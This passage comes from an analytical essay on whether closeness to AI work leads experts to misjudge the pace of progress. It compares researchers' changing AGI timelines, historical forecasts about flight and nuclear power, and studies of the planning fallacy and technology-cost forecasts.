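He also agreed with the critics of demonstrations. Videos of trained robots didn't show the labour behind them, and newcomers to the field always underestimated how hard it was. Researchers mostly got negative results, but positive ones made better stories.

Two years after cataloguing the failures of reinforcement learning, Irpan (2020) wrote in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* that the field had improved only a little faster than he had expected. The big surprise was unsupervised learning, in which systems learn from unlabelled data, and which had improved far faster than he expected. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task to learn another, had improved more slowly than he expected.

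Irpan has published three sets of dates for AGI, which he defines as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Each time, he also guessed how much of the progress towards AGI would come from computing power rather than better ideas.

| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
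| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

One of his reasons in 2020 was Yudkowsky's essay about the missing fire alarm, which describes researchers who judge the future by how hard things are with today's tools. He recognised that he had made the same mistake by not allowing enough for better tools, and he took a few years off his estimate. He pointed out that small improvements multiply, so if ten parts of the research process each get 1.26 times better, the whole process gets ten times better.

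Here Irpan, a practitioner, admits to the error that Yudkowsky described. His other main reason for shortening his dates was that he had made a different kind of mistake. He had expected a shortage of human labour to hold AI back, because larger models seemed to need ever larger hand-labelled datasets. That trend was real, but then researchers found ways to train on unlabelled text and images. OpenAI's GPT-3 was the most striking example. Irpan says he had already shortened his dates before people began playing with GPT-3, though it prompted him to explain them.

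In the 2020 post, Irpan also made the error he warned about. He wrote that a researcher's tools will always feel inadequate and that nobody should use this feeling to argue about dates. Later in the post, he guessed that giving GPT-3 any sense of intent would be much, much harder than it sounded. Within two years, OpenAI had trained models on examples of instructions and good responses, and this was enough to make them do roughly what people asked. Irpan (2024) acknowledged the mistake and noted that a model with this training and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) outperformed one with 175 billion parameters that had not had it.

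Even so, his 50% date didn't move between 2020 and 2024. He reasons that AGI will come fairly soon if making models larger keeps working, but will take a long time if it stops working. Because it kept working for those four years, he gave more weight to an early date and moved his 10% date seven years earlier. In 2020 he had tried to imagine how AGI might arrive early, through a popular app that earned enough money to pay for ever larger models, and had decided that too many things would have to go right. In 2024 he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

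### Hinton and Hofstadter reconsider the theory

Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks at Google for about ten years. He told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton left Google partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours.

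In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes on his career, Hinton attributed his change of view to his research at Google. He was trying to design analog language models, which would use much less power. An analog model's knowledge works only on the particular hardware it learned on, so it is lost when that hardware fails. But thousands of computers can run identical copies of a digital model, each learning from different data, and then pool what they have learned. People can share knowledge only slowly. Bengio, who found Hinton's argument persuasive, gives the rate of human speech as 39 bits per second.

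Hinton's reason came from working closely with models, but it was about what digital systems could eventually become, so it doesn't show whether models' failures had made him pessimistic about AI progress. In interviews that spring, he also mentioned a surprising demonstration in which Google's PaLM model explained why jokes were funny. He later told Lazarus, of The Spectator, that AI was already comparable to human intelligence, though not as good, and that many people expected it to overtake us in perhaps 20 years, perhaps five.

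Hinton has sometimes predicted progress too early. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus quotes him as saying that neural networks took about 50 years to work well, much longer than he had expected. The forecast behind his advice about radiologists was also too early. He made both errors before deciding that another of his forecasts had been too late.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has studied how people make analogies and had little to do with building modern language models. In 2022 he published a list of silly answers that GPT-3 had given to nonsense questions. For example, asked when somebody had carried the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 named a month. He concluded that GPT-3 was unaware of how little it knew.

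In a podcast interview a year later, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He noted that AI had succeeded at one task after another that had once seemed out of reach, from chess to Go to translation. He had also never thought that anything like deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he said his surprise showed that he was naive. Someone who built such models might have been less surprised, because a language model reads the words it has already written before choosing the next one, so its output feeds back into it.

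Hofstadter's change of view was also less sudden than it looked. Years earlier he had told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified by EMI, a music program whose imitation of Chopin had fooled an audience that included music professors. People who knew his private opinions say he had expressed similar fears since at least 2014. He still warned that it would be a deep mistake to treat GPT-4 and similar systems as reliable authorities about the world (The Decoder, 2023). He could believe both that their answers were unreliable and that the rate of progress was frightening, so noticing failures didn't keep his forecast low.

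### A benchmark's author and a mathematician with a bet

François Chollet had better grounds than most for calling language models' failures on ARC-AGI important, because he had designed the test and the models had done poorly on it for five years. In 2024 he argued that making the models larger would not produce AGI, and that they seemed to improve on their weak points only because people kept patching them by hand. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved most of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI.

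Chollet conceded the point immediately, but with limits. In a January 2025 post that Willison reproduced, he described the test as the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He wrote that a system that passed had some of this ability, while one that failed could hardly adapt at all. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected AGI in about five years instead of ten.

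Chollet changed his view because of a test result. He thought o3 had passed by adapting to each problem as it worked, which earlier models couldn't do. On his account, he had been right about those models. He was too pessimistic about how soon somebody would fix the weakness, much like Vitor in the bet on image composition. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes him as still looking for an alternative to scaling up what already works.

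In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. For Besiroglu to win, the papers must be in number theory and match those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal (Besiroglu, 2025). The AI must do original research without detailed mathematical guidance, using no more than $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge.

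Litt offered three-to-one odds, risking three dollars for every one he could win. He would break even if he lost a quarter of the time, so he presumably thought the AI had less than a 25% chance.

That July, AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In a response quoted by Willison (2025), Litt warned against reading too much into amazing progress. Contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He thought AI still had trouble with long-term planning and consistency, among other things, but that some or all of these weaknesses might be fixed soon. In a later interview with Epoch AI, he said the open problems AI had solved by then were about as hard as easy or medium Olympiad problems.

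In February 2026 Daniel Litt announced that he expected to lose. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he has tested AI models for years and is known as a sceptic who pushes back against hype. He wrote that he had slowly moved his predicted dates earlier over the past year, but that most of what he had to say was not factually very different from what he had written before.

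His caution in July was reasonable, because he knew exactly why an Olympiad medal might not carry over to research. But he seems to have misjudged the length of the delay, and only 11 months into a bet of about five years, he expected to lose. His case fits the claim that closeness hides progress better than most cases do, if "closeness" means knowing the task. It also shows that a practitioner who keeps testing new models can correct himself long before events force him to.

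### Two people who reasoned from their own use

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, pushed back his AI timelines. Patel (2025) called current models magical but rejected the common view that big companies were failing to use them because their managers were too stodgy. He argued instead that getting ordinary humanlike work out of a language model was hard.

He said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and that this had lengthened his timelines. The models were mediocre at these jobs, as many new employees are, but it bothered him that they didn't improve. A human editor learns from each correction, while a model starts every session with the same abilities. He thought there was an even chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish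 by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

This is an example of the first claim's mechanism, since failures he saw himself lowered his forecast. Whether they lowered it too far will depend on what happens in 2028 and 2032. His argument is better than a count of errors because he looked for a cause that might persist in the next model. In December 2025 he was still bearish about the next few years and extremely bullish about the longer run.

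Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI development at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Companies had called 2025 the year of agents, but he thought "the decade of agents" would be more accurate. He said agents couldn't yet use computers well enough or remember what they had learned. Coding agents had been of little use to him on a recent project because the code was too unlike their training data. He also cited his years working on self-driving cars, where each additional nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, had taken about as much work as the one before.

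In late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In January 2026 he said he had written about 80% of his code by hand or with autocompletion in November and left 20% to agents, and that the proportions had reversed in December. In February he wrote that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. He still complained that they made subtle conceptual errors, like a hasty junior developer.

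The failure he had described in October lasted about two months. By his own account, coding agents started working in December of a year he had said was not the year of agents. This is the clearest case of a failure disappearing in somebody's own use, but it supports the first claim only for coding. His posts that winter gave no new date for AGI, and several of his reasons for expecting it to take a decade had nothing to do with code.

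Patel and Karpathy also changed their views at the same time as many of their colleagues. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, expectations of early AGI surged after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, scepticism followed during 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent explosion in AI abilities. Meanwhile, the organisation thinks, AI had been getting a bit more useful every month. If so, some of the change that these people attributed to their own experience may have come from the people around them.

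### Those who held firm

Jeremy Howard helped develop the training methods behind today's language models and uses the models every day for research and development. He says that several times a day he sees a model go from incredibly clever to "worse than stupid", and he thinks this happens whenever his work goes beyond the model's training data. In his view, models can combine material from their training data but can't go outside it.

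Howard says that his job is to do new things, so he is constantly at or beyond the edge of the training data. He would keep seeing failures even if that edge moved outwards quickly, like the engineer who always picks tasks at the limit of what a model can do. The software engineer who compared models to a writing student no longer agrees with Howard, but that engineer's work may be less original.

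Yann LeCun ran AI research at Meta for years before leaving to start his own company. He objects mainly on theoretical grounds, because he thinks a system trained to predict text can't build the model of the physical world that intelligence needs. In early 2022 he said, as an example, that no amount of text would teach a model that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering that question correctly by the following year. LeCun could reply that answering one question correctly doesn't show that a system has a model of the world, and other examples have since replaced this one.

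LeCun has also been partly right about where the field was heading. In a 2016 talk he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake itself and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Irpan, who specialized in reinforcement learning, wrote in 2024 that the comparison had come "slightly true". LeCun's timeline for human-level AI has shortened from decades, around 2023, to several years by early 2025. But in September 2026 he still said that large language models were not a viable path to it, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

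In his reply to Hinton's 60 Minutes interview, Gary Marcus also conceded that generative AI worked better than most people had expected, but he thought the systems still made random mistakes and could not be trusted. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus mostly argues from published examples of failure, some of which he collected himself, so he relies less on daily work with models than Howard does.

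Rodney Brooks, a career roboticist, reviews how his dated predictions are holding up every January. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, and he later accepted that large language models were it, although they are a form of deep learning. He is sceptical because he has watched many technologies take longer than their promoters promised, and in 2017 he warned against judging a machine from one performance. Nothing since 2022 has refuted his scepticism about robots.

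### Which reasons would support the first claim?

| Person | Work with AI | Earlier view | Later view | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Academic laboratory | Human-level AI in decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Failures mattered less in his own use; scaling worked |
| Hinton | Research at Google | 30 to 50 years or more | Perhaps 5 to 20 years | Theory about digital models |
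| Hofstadter | Little | Too far off to worry about | 5 years, 20 years or unknown (2023) | Surprising results that upset his theory |
| Irpan | Robot learning at Google | 10% chance of AGI by 2045 (2015) | 10% by 2028 (2024) | Better tools; success of scaling |
| Chollet | Designed ARC-AGI | AGI in about 10 years | About 5 years (2025) | A test result |
| Litt | Tested models on mathematics | Bet against AI-written papers (2025) | Expects to lose (2026) | Gradual progress |
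| Karpathy | Programs with AI | Coding agents of little use (October 2025) | Agents write most of his code (2026) | Failures disappeared in his own use |
| Patel | Built small tools | Earlier AGI | Later AGI (2025) | Failures in his own use |
| Howard | Uses models daily | Limited to training data | Unchanged | Failures in his own use |
| LeCun | Led research at Meta | Language models are the wrong approach | Unchanged, but with earlier dates | Theory |
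| Marcus | Critic of published systems | Untrustworthy without new methods | Unchanged | Theory and published failures |
| Brooks | Builds robots | Slow progress | Unchanged | History of other technologies |

A person's case supports the first claim if failures they saw at work led them to expect little and they turned out to be wrong. Karpathy's case does this for coding agents. Bengio's does for language, although the failures he saw were in his laboratory's weaker systems. Irpan's admission about tools comes close, but he was talking more about the difficulty of research than about models' mistakes. Patel and Howard clearly expect little because of failures they saw at work, but it's too early to know whether they are wrong.

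Theoretical reasons don't settle the question. Hinton and LeCun are both leading experts on neural networks, and their theories led them to opposite conclusions about language models. A surprising demonstration, such as o3's score or the answers that unsettled Hofstadter, could mean that someone had been expecting too little, or that they were dazzled by a performance, as in the second claim. The later ARC-AGI scores suggest that o3's result was not a fluke.

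### Why these cases can't measure the bias

Researchers who publicly changed their views after 2022 are a biased sample, because those who were right all along had no change to report. Suppose that 1,000 researchers worked closely with models in 2022 and only 5% of them underestimated future progress. If the other 95% saw no reason to write about it, the essays of 2023 would all describe underestimates, just as they would if 95% had underestimated progress. Researchers who had already built their careers around scaling also worked closely with models, and ChatGPT gave them no reason to say they had been wrong.

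Starting in 2022 skews the sample further toward researchers who came to expect faster progress, because the people ChatGPT surprised had nearly always expected slower progress. A sample starting in 2016 would also include many people who had expected driverless taxis by 2020 and then lowered their expectations.

There is no comparison group either. Journalists asked Hinton and Bengio why they changed their views because they were famous, but nobody asked a sample of people outside the field, such as dentists or accountants, when they used to expect human-level AI. Many of them probably underestimated AI progress too, and working with weak systems can't explain their error. Hofstadter, the person in the table who worked least with modern AI, seems to have been as surprised as anyone.

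The researchers' explanations may be inaccurate even when they are honest. People who have changed their minds tend to look back for a reason that makes sense, and a mistake about tools or a weakness in the laboratory makes a better story than a change in what their friends were saying. Bengio wrote his account about nine months after ChatGPT's release, when he was already campaigning for caution, and he warned that his own thinking was probably still subject to cognitive biases. Irpan's 2015 figures come from a post he wrote in 2020, and he admitted that his 2020 dates came from a gut feeling. A further problem is that Hofstadter's public criticism of GPT-3 came years after he had begun to worry in private.

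Statements that people made before they knew the outcome are therefore better evidence than their later explanations. Irpan guessed that it would be very hard to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and he published that guess, with his reasons, while the question was still open. Litt also made his bet before the outcome was known, and it has stakes and a deadline, though he will have to decide for himself in 2030 whether he has lost.

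## Did people close to earlier technologies underrate them?

Early forecasts about aeroplanes and nuclear power can now be checked, unlike most forecasts about AI. People who think that working closely on a technology makes its progress harder to see often cite remarks by Wilbur Wright, Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi, as Yudkowsky did in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". All three were among the people closest to the work, but historical sources support only parts of each story.

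### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In a 1908 speech, excerpted in Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He made the remark after a disappointing summer in which their glider had produced far less lift than they had calculated. The brothers flew in December 1903. But Wilbur was poking fun at himself seven years after the remark, and according to the brothers' authorised biography of 1943, he said a thousand years.

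A year earlier he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". After the bad summer he and Orville built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wings. So he may have meant fifty years as a real forecast, or he may just have been fed up. The essay *Overconfident Pessimism* treats it as a forecast and suggests that he was "zoomed in" on the difficulty. On this view, he couldn't see how to solve the problem and wrongly took that as evidence that the solution was far away.

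Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. According to The Times, he said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing a new accelerator that fired protons at atoms. He was right that this uses more energy on average than it releases. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* adds that he limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the time, and that physicists including Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed. Two days after the speech, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, left out these qualifications.

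A 1939 biography gives a less cautious version, in which Rutherford said that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. That is a forecast, and it was wrong. The first reactor ran nine years after the speech, and a reactor produced electricity nine years after that.

Rutherford may not have believed his own public doubts about atomic energy, though. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw atomic weapons and talked down the prospect to delay them. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace. But Jenkin has to infer the motive, and the doubts Rutherford expressed in 1923, according to the newspaper report *The Power of the Atom*, could have been either sincere or an attempt to hide what he thought.

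Leo Szilard, a physicist who had not yet worked on atomic nuclei, read the 1933 speech and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought of the chain reaction while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbs one neutron splits and releases two, each of those can split another atom, and so on. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilard recalled that he couldn't interest the physicists he told about it.

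Szilard seemed at first to be a newcomer who saw what the specialists had missed, but he then spent much of the next five years looking for an element that would work. He suspected beryllium because of an error in the published mass of helium, and later he ruled out indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction, because he couldn't make it work. Within weeks he heard that German chemists had split uranium, the element he needed, and he cancelled the letter. His story supports the first claim better than Rutherford's does, because he had been the most hopeful man in the field and his own failed experiments led him to give up on the idea.

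Outsiders didn't necessarily expect more. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard read in 1932, set an atomic war in 1956, eleven years after atomic bombs were actually used. Because the book was fiction, the date may not have been a prediction.

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions in uranium, and Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, about 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. This account comes from Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi at the time and told the story some twenty years later.

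Yudkowsky restated Fermi's 10% chance of a chain reaction in uranium as 90% confidence that it was impossible, which is arithmetically the same but sounds much more like a blunder. Fermi had thought of the idea independently of Szilard and was soon testing it. By March 1939, both men's experiments had found the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but admitted he had not kept the citation.

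A few months later, Fermi and Szilard made the opposite mistake. They measured uranium in water, found that it gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and were inclined to think this design would sustain a chain reaction. A visiting physicist, George Placzek, explained why it wouldn't. Szilard switched to graphite, which Fermi used for the first reactor in 1942.

### Why remembered misses can't give a rate

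*Overconfident Pessimism* contains a good objection to its own examples. Its author had originally called scientists he knew overconfident because they kept saying that difficult inventions were more than fifty years away. When a reader asked about the pessimistic predictions that had come true, he withdrew the accusation because he didn't know how the scientists' other predictions had turned out.

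Even perfect forecasters would sometimes be as wrong as Wilbur. Suppose an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and nobody can know more than that. The average wait is fifty years, so "fifty years" is the best forecast every year until the invention arrives. But about 4% of such inventions will arrive within two years of any given forecast. If 500 experts each make this forecast about a different invention, we should expect about 20 of them to be as wrong as Wilbur, and people will quote those 20 forecasts a century later.

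The same 20 stories could also come from just 25 forecasts by experts who nearly always expect too little. As with the researchers who changed their views after 2022, we can't tell from the misses alone how many forecasts came true. People rarely quote pessimistic forecasts that were right, such as engineers' predictions in 1950 that ordinary families would not own flying cars by 2000.

### Early AI researchers who expected too much

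In AI, by contrast, some prominent early researchers overestimated how fast the technology would progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon, who had co-written some of the first AI programs, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

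Simon and Minsky worked with programs far weaker than any chatbot and must have seen them fail constantly, yet they forecast rapid progress. Early successes seem to have impressed them more than the failures did, an error Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy. But people remember these forecasts because they were so wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often people close to a technology overrate it either.

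In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to look beyond famous cases by analysing a database of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably with each other, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. In both groups, the most common prediction was that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

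If closeness had a strong effect in either direction, the experts' dates should have been clearly earlier or later than laypeople's. But the comparison uses published predictions rather than a survey, and people tend to publish a prediction when they have something striking to say, so cautious experts and cautious laypeople may both be missing. A large share of the dates were also still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the two groups' predictions but couldn't fully check their accuracy.

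*Overconfident Pessimism* quotes a passage explaining why some forecasts are harder than others. Some progress comes from "grind", the combined effort of many engineers, which averages out to a fairly steady trend. Other progress needs an insight, which is harder to predict. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Szilard could have tested elements for years at a predictable pace, but he had no way to predict the discovery of fission.

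### Forecasts of one's own project

Psychologists have better evidence about how people forecast their own work. The usual error, called the planning fallacy, is to expect a project to go faster than similar projects have gone, despite knowing about them.

In a 1993 paper on risk-taking, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. About a year in, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had done. The specialist said that about 40% had given up, that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and that this team was slightly below average. Yet the specialist's own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team ended up taking eight years.

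Kahneman and Lovallo called an estimate based on thinking through the plan the inside view, and one based on how similar cases turned out the outside view. The specialist had the knowledge for both but used only the first until somebody asked about similar cases. A person who thinks through a plan pictures its steps, but most delays come from things that aren't in the plan.

In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days, but they took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Even their average worst-case estimate, 49 days, was too short. In the same series of studies, people who predicted how long somebody else would take did not show this optimism, so closeness to a project made people expect too much. Experience seems to help somewhat, since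 software professionals with more relevant experience have tended to give more accurate and less optimistic estimates.

Elon Musk's missed dates for self-driving cars look like examples of the planning fallacy, at least if he believed them. But an engineer predicting when her own feature will ship is making a different kind of forecast than when she predicts what the world's best AI model will do next year.

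### Specialists in technology surveys

Technology surveys come closer to the second kind of forecast. In a Delphi survey, panellists answer the same questions in two or more rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's earlier ones. Governments have used these surveys to forecast inventions. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Delphi Austria* describes a two-round survey, completed in 1998, of 1,127 people from research, business, public administration and user groups. They assessed nearly 300 technical and organisational innovations that were likely to matter over the next 15 years.

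Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002) combined this survey with a German one from 1993. Panellists had rated their own knowledge of each innovation, and the higher they rated it, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated themselves top specialists, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, particularly about whether an innovation would be realised and who would profit from it. Tichy attributed the specialists' optimism to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it.

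This is the opposite of what the first claim predicts. It also differs from the usual story of inventors who are too attached to a radical idea, because the specialists' optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. The Austrian panel as a whole somewhat doubted that organisational innovations would work.

But Tichy was writing in 2002, when most of the 15 years covered by the Austrian survey still lay ahead. He could show that specialists expected more than other panellists did, but not yet whether the specialists were too optimistic or the others too pessimistic. He also relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and confident people may both rate their knowledge highly and be optimistic about the future.

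Hope may explain some of the specialists' optimism. Hinesight describes research, also based on Delphi surveys, which found that both experts and laypeople overestimate the probability of desirable events and underestimate that of undesirable ones. Specialists usually want their field to succeed. AI is unusual because some of the people who work on it, like Bengio, are afraid of it succeeding.

### The falling cost of clean energy

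Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested two ways of predicting energy costs. One was to ask experts for a range of likely costs, and the other was to fit a simple rule to past data. For the six energy technologies with both kinds of data, they compared forecasts from various past years with the actual costs in 2019.

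They used Moore's law, which here means that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, which means that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If the percentage in Wright's law is 20, three doublings reduce the cost to about 51% of what it was (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

The rules gave closer middle forecasts than the experts did, and their ranges contained the 2019 costs more often. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, along with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. For example, if each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, a policy that leads to five doublings instead of three would lower costs to 33% of their starting level instead of 51%. Forecasters couldn't have learned from past costs that governments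 were about to subsidise solar panels.

Here, known outcomes show that people close to several technologies underestimated them. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many published projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

But the experts' closeness to the technologies can explain only part of their error, because forecasts from the rules, which don't rely on anyone's experience, also underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues didn't survey outsiders, who may have done worse. The six technologies also aren't independent tests, because the same policies affected all of them. One of the researchers makes this point in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* and adds that the study covers only one period.

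The experts were also overconfident. Their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than those from the rules. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that such overconfidence is common, and that actual costs and performance too often fall outside experts' ranges.

Experts may have social reasons to keep their forecasts close to current prices. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that an expert who says a cost will drop by 80% in ten years risks being laughed out of the room, although the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that scientists lose no prestige when something they called far away arrives early, but look like mere enthusiasts when they predict a success that doesn't happen. If so, some experts may privately expect more progress than they predict in public. Gambhir also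 warned that costs might stop falling, and solar prices did rise a little in early 2021.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) gives another reason to prefer rules. Experts may all use the same information, follow each other or have a financial interest, and their accuracy is very hard to measure. A rule can be tested on decades of data for many technologies, so forecasters know its typical error before they rely on it. METR's time horizon is attractive for the same reason, though it has only a few years of data.

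Experts still have information that a forecasting rule needs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study that asked experts how complicated each component was and how much it had to be adapted to each site, rather than what it would cost. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies of that type. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. In AI, this would mean asking an engineer what kind of failure she is seeing, then looking up how long failures of that kind have lasted.

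### Optimistic about a project, cautious about a field

People may be too optimistic about their own projects and too cautious about the pace of their whole field, which would reconcile these results. Both errors could come from the inside view. Someone planning her own project leaves out delays she can't foresee. When she thinks about the field, she also leaves out other teams' ideas she hasn't heard of.

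Suppose 20 teams are working on the same problem, and each has a 10% chance of solving it within three years but believes its chance is 30%. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A researcher who judges the field by her own team's prospects will put that chance at 30%, which is far too low even though she is overconfident about her team.

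An AI engineer who fit this pattern would promise her own product by too early a date and be surprised by the next model from another company. The pattern sounds plausible. Four of the eight cases below fit it, and the other four fit only in part or not at all.

| Case | Forecast about | Error | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman's curriculum team | Own project | Too optimistic | Yes |
| Students' theses | Own project | Too optimistic | Yes |
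| Uranium in water, 1939 | Own design | Too optimistic | Yes |
| Clean-energy costs up to 2019 | Field | Too cautious | Yes |
| Simon in 1965 | Field | Too optimistic | No |
| Green hydrogen and carbon capture in the 2022 forecasting tournament | Field | Too optimistic | No |
| Top specialists in the Delphi surveys | Field | More optimistic than other panellists, but not scored | Probably not |
| Wilbur Wright in 1901 | Both | Too cautious | Only for the field |

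The evidence for the first half is good, because experiments have measured people's optimism about their own tasks. The second half rests mainly on energy costs, where one wave of subsidies could account for much of the error. The table also mixes different kinds of people. Only the curriculum specialist in the table made forecasts about both his own project and his whole field that were later scored, and he was accurate about other teams rather than too cautious.

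Another possibility is that the technology's stage matters more than whose project it is. Solar panels and batteries were already on sale and getting cheaper every year, and the language models that surprised forecasters after 2021 were already improving quickly. Experts underestimated how long those trends would continue. They overestimated progress toward machines with general intelligence in 1965 and toward capturing carbon dioxide from the air in 2022, when there was little or no trend to extend. This would explain why experts in the same field expected too much of AI in the 1960s and too little around 2022. It doesn't explain Wilbur Wright, who had no trend to extend and still expected too little, or Tichy's specialists, who were most optimistic about the least pioneering ideas.

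## Is closeness the cause, or job choice, money and access to newer models?

The companies that build the best AI models see the most of them, yet their leaders forecast faster progress than almost anyone. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's results, puts industry leaders' predictions of human-level AI at 2026 to 2029, well before the dates that LEAP's experts favoured. If seeing failures lowered people's forecasts as much as some critics suggest, these companies should have many doubters.

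AI-company leaders don't necessarily speak for their staff. Karger and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. In their survey, the median AI-company employee expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year and the share of people in work or looking for it to fall only slightly, as did the median economist, superforecaster and member of the public. LEAP likewise found few differences between its groups of experts. The survey's forecasts are about the economy, and someone could make them while expecting very capable AI that spreads slowly. Still, they suggest that the gap between insiders and outsiders is widest for company leaders, who also have the most money and reputation at stake.

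### Who joins a laboratory

People who expect AI to improve quickly have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's forecast as the result of what they know about AI and unrelated traits such as general optimism. If optimists enter the field more often, its members will expect faster progress than equally well-informed people picked at random would. The same bias should arise again when some AI researchers choose to specialise in AGI.

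The main evidence is a collection of published predictions that Yudkowsky's institute compiled. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, describes how a colleague sorted the predictors into groups. For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median year by which each group thought human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

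| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

About 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. Grace thought that job choice must account for some of this, but that AGI researchers might also be overoptimistic about their own projects, or close enough to the work to know something that others didn't.

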